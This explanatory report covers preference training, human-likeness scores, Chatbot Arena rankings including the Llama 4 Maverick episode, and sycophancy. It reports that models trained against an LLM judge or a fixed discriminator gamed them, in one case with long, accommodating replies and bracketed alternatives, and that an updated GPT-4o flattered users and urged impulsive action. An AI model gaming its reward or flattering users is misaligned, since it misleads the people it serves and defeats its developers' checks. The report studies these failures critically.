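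score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b

where a₁ to a₁₆ are the ratings, w₁ to w₁₆ the weights, and b a constant, −2.662. It is the logarithm of the odds that the speaker is human, so each extra point on a trait multiplies those odds by e to the power of its weight. These are some of the weights:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies without over-explaining | +1.37 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | +0.71 |
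| Lowercase texting style | +0.47 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

An extra point for brevity nearly quadruples the odds that a reply is human, while an extra point for natural, idiomatic phrasing halves them, which is strange for a measure of naturalness. Nine of the 16 traits have negative weights, although GPT-5 proposed all 16 as signs of a human.

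There are several likely reasons. GPT-5 picked the wrong partner in more than a third of the games, and the list included its statements from those games. The regression could therefore show that some of the supposed signs of a person were more common in machines. Many of the machines were also instructed, as part of a persona, to use slang and draw on internet culture, so cultural references may have become a sign of a machine following its prompt. Finally, the traits overlap. The weight for idiomatic phrasing applies when the other ratings, including casual brevity, are held constant, so it doesn't mean that idiomatic speakers were usually machines.

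All of these results depend on who took part and how the researchers prompted the models. Hasan and colleagues write that the weights are not a universal measure of human-likeness. With other prompts or older participants, the regression could easily have given idiomatic phrasing a positive weight.

The ranking did carry over to one new setting. The researchers scored 146 conversations from a study of communication about cancer, half with human actors playing patients and half with GPT-3.5. A randomly chosen human conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen machine one about 91 per cent of the time. But the average human conversation scored −1.66, which the formula translates into a 16 per cent chance that the speaker is a person, so a score of zero no longer separated people from machines. GPT-3.5 was an old model by then, and its turns were longer than the actors', so length alone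 may explain part of the result.

### Training on the HAL score

To use the score for training, Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 patients with biographies and medical complaints. Eight language models took turns producing conversations, seven for each patient, and GPT-5 rated them all. The researchers paired conversations about the same patient, kept the pairs whose scores differed clearly, and labelled the higher-scoring conversation in each pair as preferred. This gave 7,175 pairs for DPO, with no person choosing between replies.

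They trained seven models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The score rose in all of them, with no clear relation to model size. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which they examined most closely, brevity changed the most, as its weight in the score would suggest. Ratings on several other traits became more uniform across conversations. Scores on two tests of emotional intelligence held up in the larger models and mostly improved in the smaller ones. They did not test other abilities.

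For the human evaluation, 69 people each played a doctor and talked to two simulated patients at a time, then said which seemed more human and how sure they were. A sure answer counted as a full win, and a "likely" answer counted as three quarters of a win.

| Model | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B after training on HAL | 227 | 61.78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B before | 207 | 53.62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.29% |

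The win rates combine results against both opponents, and GPT-4o-mini lost to either version of Qwen most of the time. Only 108 of the 326 comparisons put the trained model against its own starting point, and the other 218 involved GPT-4o-mini. The paper also gives Elo ratings, which predict the result of a match from the difference between two ratings. The ratings of 1,557 and 1,519 correspond to an expected score of about 55 per cent for the trained model in a direct match. With 108 comparisons, two equally good models could easily produce that score by chance. The training probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table.

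Afterwards, 55 participants described how they had decided. Twenty-two mentioned brevity, 18 looked for familiar signs of AI writing such as the long dash, and 14 relied on intuition. Since brevity also had the largest weight in the score, much of HAL's effect may come from shorter replies. A comparison with a model told only to keep its answers short would have tested this.

### Training on a judge or on real replies

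In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained a model to read the beginning of a conversation and write what the person said next. The model was the instruction-tuned, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short dialogues that people wrote to represent everyday talk.

In the first method, the model wrote 16 candidate replies to each context, and an LLM judge, another copy of the same 3-billion-parameter model, compared each one with the real reply. The judge gave up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for including all the same information. Reinforcement learning then made the better-scoring candidates more probable.

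The second method was SFT on the real replies. Each method also had a version in which the model wrote out some reasoning before it replied. For SFT this creates a difficulty, because the dataset contains replies but no reasoning that led to them. Gandhi and colleagues let the model generate its own reasoning z for a context x and trained it to raise the average log-probability of the real reply y. This average can never exceed the quantity they wanted to maximise:

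log p(y | x) ≥ average over z of log p(y | x, z)

Suppose two pieces of reasoning are equally likely and give the real reply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The reply's overall probability is 0.3, and the logarithm of that is −1.20. The average of the two separate logarithms is lower, at −1.50. Raising this average therefore raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall probability. Each update makes the real reply more probable after the reasoning the model wrote. It also makes a piece of reasoning more common if it gave the real reply a higher probability than the other attempts did.

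Two people compared 100 replies from each version of the model with the real replies, without knowing which were which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. The table also shows the average log-probability of the real replies under each version, where higher is better.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original tuning | −3.56 | 36.5% |
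| LLM judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| LLM judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies (SFT) | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, yet the replies won no comparisons. The model had learned to write long, overly accommodating messages that repeated what the other speaker said. Sometimes it put several possible replies in brackets, which gave it more chances to match the real one. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the model found others.

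This is strong evidence against the reward they used, but that reward did not measure naturalness. The judge checked whether a reply matched the content of one real message, so it had the same problem as BLEU, but with meaning instead of wording. A long reply is also more likely to include everything in a short one. The researchers had tried asking about style and the speaker's intention, but dropped both because the judges' scores agreed poorly with people's. A stronger judge might have worked for longer. The same tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, but it was too expensive to use in training. The KL penalty was also weak, with β at 0.01 or less.

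The two models trained on real replies came close to 50 per cent, the level at which they would be indistinguishable from the dataset. With 200 votes in all, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the experiment can't show that reasoning improved on plain SFT. DailyDialog is also a narrow target, because its dialogues are short exchanges between two people about everyday matters. A model that has learned their style may still sound odd when it explains a tax form.

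Among these five models, people gave higher ratings to the ones that assigned real replies a higher probability, in line with the Meena result. Likelihood seems to be a good measure when the test conversations resemble those a developer wants the model to imitate. But nobody has a similar collection of ideal human replies to everything people ask a chatbot.

### Why one judge helped and the other did harm

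Both groups turned an LLM judge's ratings into a training signal, with opposite results. Hasan and colleagues had a much stronger judge, and they fitted the weights to records of who was human. They also used DPO on a fixed set of conversations, while Gandhi's team used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for exploiting any weakness it finds in the judge. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

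In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) held more of the conditions constant. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play the user of a chatbot, first with SFT on real users' messages and then with reinforcement learning, where they compared several rewards for naturalness. One reward came from a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. The table shows how often at least one of three detectors classified a simulated conversation as real.

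| Reward for naturalness | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| LLM judge, choosing between real and simulated | 24.5% |
| Discriminator trained once | 11.3% |
| None | 42.0% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Training on an LLM judge's naturalness ratings made the messages easier to detect than leaving naturalness out of the reward. Training on a fixed discriminator did even worse, because the model soon settled on a narrow range of message lengths that the discriminator classified as human. HAL's score is also a fixed classifier, so it would probably fail in a similar way in long reinforcement learning runs.

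Retraining the discriminator only partly prevented such tricks. The SFT model had a pass rate of 68.2 per cent before any reinforcement learning. On the strictest detector, which Gul and colleagues trained separately for each model, the average probability of being real fell from 25.3 per cent after SFT to 9.4 per cent by the end of training. Real conversations scored 96.4 per cent. All of these figures come from software, which may detect differences that no reader would notice.

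### How far LLM judges agree with people

Gandhi and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's scores with human ratings of 50 conversations and found that agreement varied by question. The correlation was only 0.35 for style and 0.34 for the speaker's intention, but above 0.5 for the two questions about content.

In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) found better agreement when the judge could compare a simulated user with a real one who had the same goal. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated how similar the two were in style and behaviour. Its rank correlation with human experts was between 0.61 and 0.70 across three datasets. When it instead chose which of two users sounded more human, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.67.

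These correlations are high enough to help rank systems, but the scores depend on the judge. Hathidara and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and had several models judge the conversations. Their average similarity scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81. GPT-4o and GPT-5 picked the simulated user over the real one more than half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about half the time or less. The researchers suspect that models may favour text from their own family. They recommend using several judges, and they treat human-likeness as specific to a type of conversation, since a message that sounds right in casual chat may sound wrong when someone is looking for information.

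A developer with a stated purpose, such as training doctors with simulated patients, can therefore build a partial measure and check it against people in that setting. HAL measures whether a machine could pass for a patient or a stranger in a short chat, and the DailyDialog experiments measure whether it could supply the next line of small talk. But someone asking a general chatbot for help usually knows that it is a machine and may not want it to pretend to be human. None of these studies measures whether the chatbot's answers sound natural to that person, or whether they still would after months of use. The only related judgement developers can collect in large numbers is which of two replies people like better.

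## Llama 4 Maverick and the use of human votes as a score

The best-known public collection of such judgements comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two language models and vote for the better reply. The research organisation LMSYS launched it in April 2023. According to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it became LMArena in September 2024 and is now called Arena. The site uses the votes to rank finished chatbots. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that a different version of the model had earned there.

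### From votes to a ranking

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, describes how they are collected. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway the result.

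A plain win rate would flatter a model that had met only weak opponents. The Arena therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT's reward model, but with one score S for each chatbot instead of one for each reply. On the scale it uses,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A model with a 10-point lead over another wins 51 per cent of the time, one with a 100-point lead 64 per cent, and one with a 400-point lead 91 per cent. The scores also predict the results of matches that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these predictions depend on an unbiased sample of comparisons.

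LMSYS (2024) explained in its policy for the site that another test was necessary because most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, which may end up in a model's training data, whereas visitors to the Arena keep writing new ones. It added that multiple-choice exams show little about how a model handles open-ended requests. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 votes and found that the votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements.

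Using votes also means that nobody has to define a good reply, but a vote doesn't record why the visitor preferred one reply to the other. The visitor may have checked the facts, enjoyed the tone or assumed that the longer answer was more thorough.

### The two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Meta claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick, "with an experimental chat version" scoring 1417 in the Arena. The downloadable model was a different version, and testers soon noticed that the two behaved very differently.

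The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) covered the rankings over the next week. The Arena's "style control" corrects for length and formatting.

| Version of Maverick | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 2nd | 1417 |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th | 1307 |
| Released | 32nd | not given |

The Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It then added the released version, which had fallen to 32nd place by 12 April. AiNews reported that several older models did better, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder noted that many models had nearly equal scores, so the gap of 30 places may exaggerate the difference.

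Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said it had optimised this version for "conversationality". The announcement was still misleading because it used one model's score to promote another.

The published battles showed that the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In an extreme example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, the model was asked "what time is it?" and replied with several bulleted options with bold text and emojis, but did not answer the question. On the blog thezvi, one reader gave sarcastic instructions for winning votes that began with praising the user. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on Tülu 3 and writes Interconnects, called the experimental model's character "juvenile"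 but thought the released model had "a reasonable tone".

Critics chose these examples, so they don't show how the model usually replied. Meta's and the Arena's statements don't explain how Meta trained it. Preference optimisation is the obvious explanation for the style, but training on different example replies could have produced much the same result. The episode is better evidence of what voters like than of which training stage produced the style.

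### Length, formatting and tone

The Arena's researchers had already studied the effect of style in August 2024, partly because they wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model as if it were another competitor:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β is a model's strength, each z measures a difference in style between the two replies, and each γ is the weight of that difference. For length, z is based on the difference in tokens divided by the total number of tokens. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 on this measure for replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40. The other style features are counts of headings, bold text and lists.

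The regression can separate style from strength because a model's replies vary. If a model wins more often when its reply is unusually long compared with its opponent's, the regression attributes some of its success to length. In an invented example, model A beats model B 64 per cent of the time, a lead of 100 points. If A's replies are typically long enough to add 0.4 to the sum in the formula, length accounts for about 70 of those points. With replies of equal length, A would win only 54 per cent of the time.

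Length had a much larger effect than the formatting features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Length and formatting can't fully explain Maverick's ranking, because the experimental version was still fifth after the correction for them. A later analysis by the Arena also corrected for the number of emojis and the tone of the reply, which a Google model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these additions, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

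Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. The margin over neutral replies is what we would expect from a 100-point lead. Some of that margin may reflect the quality of the replies, since these win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the cheerful ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them.

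All these estimates come from replies that models happened to write, not from an experiment that varied only style. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem where the better answer is also longer because it shows the steps. The regression would treat some of that answer's substance as style, and the corrected score would be unfair to the model that wrote it.

Automatic comparisons have a similar weakness. AlpacaEval and WildBench, which both use LLM judges, now correct for length because models trained on preferences so often won by writing more. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

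### Choosing the best of many variants

A company can also raise its score by testing many models and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million battles and found 27 private Meta models in the Arena in the month before Llama 4's release. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's strength, even when the models are identical, because each score includes some luck. If a company enters 50 copies of one model and each receives 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, each score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 random draws is typically 2.25 standard errors above the average, so the highest-scoring copy would look about 14 points better than it is. The Arena gave a similar figure in its reply to Singh and colleagues,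 about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and added that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* contains much larger estimates from a simulation, but they are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The Arena correctly objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

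Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. Two identical copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The Arena pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores gave no evidence of a real difference. But a company that can pick the higher score still benefits from the noise.

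The more important disagreement is about real differences between variants. The Arena argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, "and that is a good thing". Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that it helps them find the model that suits the Arena. If Meta chose the experimental Maverick this way, its high rank may have reflected voters' real preference rather than luck, in which case more votes would not have corrected the score.

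Companies can also train on data they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of this data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7 per cent. They also fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but brought little benefit on other tasks. The fine-tuning was SFT, so a model can adapt to the Arena without preference optimisation.

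The Arena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 prompts and an LLM judge, so it can't show a gain in human votes. It also said that any company could test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they began the audit after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals.

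### The case for style

Voters who like a reply for its style aren't necessarily making a mistake. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is". People pay for a new book that retells familiar history well, and a chatbot that is clearer or more fun is a better product. He attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 models to a personality that was cleverer and more succinct than their rivals', so voters evidently don't always choose the longer reply.

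He illustrates the effect of training with two checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. When asked what RLHF is, the SFT model writes four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, the model gives similar information but divides it into numbered points with bold labels, then adds lists of applications and challenges. The second reply might be much more useful for preparing a presentation, but a reader who only wanted a definition would have to read more to find it.

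Lambert accepts that developers can take this too far. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that DPO improved its first models' human ratings but lowered their benchmark scores. Lambert also criticises papers that claim a small model beats GPT-4 because it wins on a chat test, but he considers Starling Beta a success. Preference training made its replies longer and moved it up ten places in the Arena, and he thinks the extra length helped the people rating it.

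His argument makes it hard to call either version of the Arena's ranking the true one. Padding raises a model's uncorrected score, and the correction may also remove credit for a well-organised answer. We would need to know whether the formatting helped people with their task, but they vote right after reading, when a long answer may only seem thorough. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly.

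### The Arena's rules in 2026

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists style control as the Arena's default view for the ranking of 28 October 2026. This correction covers only the features in the Arena's regression, so a company could still gain votes through a habit that the regression leaves out.

The Arena also tightened its rules on unreleased models, most recently in April 2026. A company must confirm in writing that the model it tests is identical to the one it intends to release. The score is preliminary until the model is released. If the two models differ, or if the model isn't public within two weeks of the score being published, the Arena removes it from the ranking until it can test the public version.

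Under these rules, Meta could have kept the experimental Maverick's score only by releasing that version to everyone, rather than a different model.

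## The GPT-4o update that agreed too much

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Votes in the Arena affect a chatbot's ranking, but this reward fed users' judgements directly into training. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

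OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, or deference. A sycophantic model moves towards what the user believes or wants to hear when the evidence does not support it.

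The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI trains its chat models with SFT and then reinforcement learning, as it did for InstructGPT, but now combines many reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update changed several things at once, including the use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

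Training on the thumbs reward is a form of preference optimisation, since it raises the probability of replies that people like. Unlike the comparisons in earlier sections, a thumb rates one reply instead of choosing between two, and it comes from the person who asked the question.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to tip the model towards deference. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not describe what the primary reward measured. It also did not report training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the thumbs reward made the model more deferential.

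The two posts also leave it unclear how OpenAI used the thumbs data before this update. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs as a signal it already used to teach its models, and blames too much attention to "short-term feedback". In the second, it presents the reward based on thumbs as new in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way.

OpenAI reported that its standard evaluations looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new model with those of everyone else. None of its pre-release tests measured deference. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they mostly worried about tone and style, and none named deference as the problem. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

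The A/B tests were very unlikely to catch the problem because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. These measures are close to what the new reward had trained the model to improve, so a model that learned to please users at the expense of good advice would do well on both the tests and the reward.

### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

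A preference signal might favour agreement because the person choosing finds the agreeable reply kinder, shares the mistake it endorses, or cannot tell which reply is right.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a preference about 18 months before the GPT-4o update. It first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta deferred to users. For example, their accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

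The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature mattered:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices in pairs it was not fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

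Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply was preferred. The effect was small, however, because no single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage, so the labels rewarded both agreement and accuracy, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. They tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for detail, since the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply,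 but for the most difficult misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

Crowd workers who compared the same kinds of reply also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. Flattery can't explain their errors, because they were judging replies to other people's mistaken beliefs. They had no internet access, and the false replies were unusually convincing because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. More feedback from people working under these conditions would not necessarily fix the problem.

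Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. With an earlier Claude model, raising N to 32 made two of three kinds of deference less common. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise a text because the user liked it and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The model was already deferential before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages must have contributed. The next section examines this question using open checkpoints.

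### Agreement that the user deserves

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged whether each user's claim was valid before looking at the reply, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't deference. A language model then graded the replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgement of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority's 92 per cent of the time.

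The study covered three preference datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values and has annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
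| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in the Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally reward flattery. They add that a model could still wrongly learn from such data to associate reward with agreement in general, instead of with agreement that the user deserves.

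The Arena votes are less reassuring than this conclusion. When visitors made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, a larger margin than for valid factual claims. For the same kind of invalid claim, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena visitors judge replies to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or down, so they may be defending their own conduct. The three datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions, any of which could explain the gap.

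### When training amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreement in the data is not enough to predict how often the tuned model will agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which training makes agreement more common. It starts from the closed-form optimum in the section on InstructGPT, which multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β). The paper's β is the inverse of the β in this report, where a larger β means less movement from the reference model.

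Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if the reply y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The reference model's probability of agreeing is then the average of A over its replies, E[A]. Under the optimal policy it becomes E[A exp(r/β)] / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same replies. Subtracting the first from the second gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

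because the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when, among the replies that the reference model would write, agreeing tends to go with a high exponentiated reward.

Since a reply here either agrees or doesn't, we can write the result in a form that is easier to calculate:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

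p is the starting probability of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over correcting replies. The table applies the formula to three invented cases at β = 0.5.

| Agreement before | Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

In the first case, m₁ is e² = 7.39 and m₀ is e¹ = 2.72, so Z is 0.30 × 7.39 + 0.70 × 2.72 = 4.12. Agreement rises by 0.21 × 4.67 / 4.12 = 0.24, from 0.30 to 0.54. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.5 in reward means labellers choose the agreeing reply 62 per cent of the time. So a moderate preference among labellers is enough to turn a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees. If labellers prefer corrections by the same margin, the same training makes the model more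 truthful.

The last row shows why knowledge offers some protection. When a model almost never endorses the false belief, the reward has little to amplify, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that confidence in the right answer nearly eliminates the effect. But this depends on β, and with a penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, even this model would in theory end up agreeing almost every time.

The strength of the penalty can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten have a reward of 0.5 and the tenth, unusually clear and tactful, has a reward of 3. Corrections then average 0.75, less than agreeing replies. With a strong penalty (β = 5), the share of agreeing replies rises from 0.30 to 0.31. With a weaker one (β = 0.5), the exponential gives the excellent corrections so much weight that the share falls to 0.07. We can predict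 the direction from average rewards alone only when the penalty is strong.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the average rewards back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction can create a gap between the average rewards of the two groups. The gap depends on the average log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing reply. This average can be negative even if labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons, because they may reject a few agreeing replies overwhelmingly. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own prompts, and the paper conjectures that the bias is worse when the labeller also wrote the prompt, since that person shares the mistaken belief.

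The formula also shows how OpenAI's account of the April update could be right. In another invented example, the primary reward scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 0.8 higher than corrections. With only the primary reward and β = 0.5, the probability of agreement falls from 0.30 to 0.16. If OpenAI adds the thumbs reward at full weight, agreement scores 0.4 higher overall and its probability rises to 0.49. The primary reward still favours corrections as strongly as before, but the thumbs reward outweighs it. At half weight, the two rewards would cancel out, and the probability would stay at 0.30.

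### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. The supportive replies had a higher average score than the corrective ones on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges.

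So these reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but they would push a chatbot towards the user's mistake on a large minority. The figure is approximate because the instruction to agree may also have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also have no clear error to correct, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

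The researchers next divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, which had been through SFT. Selecting from more samples made the chosen reply agree more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on those where correction had. Selection can have a large effect even with few samples. If every agreeing reply outscored every correction, and a model agreed 30 per cent of the time, selecting from four samples would produce an agreeing reply 76 per cent of the time.

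This result supports the theory, but the test was not very demanding because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then selected the replies. In a comparison using actual training, the SFT model agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO than before, as the theory predicts, but this evidence comes from only one pair of checkpoints.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement too much, a developer could subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that would stop training from making the model more deferential than it was at the start. Among all policies that satisfy this condition, they chose the one with the lowest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. The answer is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief, with

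λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

if m₁ is larger than m₀, and no penalty otherwise. In the first row of the table above, λ is 0.5 × log(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5. That removes the entire lead in reward, and agreement stays at 0.30. The penalty leaves the relative odds among agreeing replies as they were, and likewise among corrections. It also leaves the model's original deference in place, so a developer who wants agreement below 0.30 needs a larger λ.

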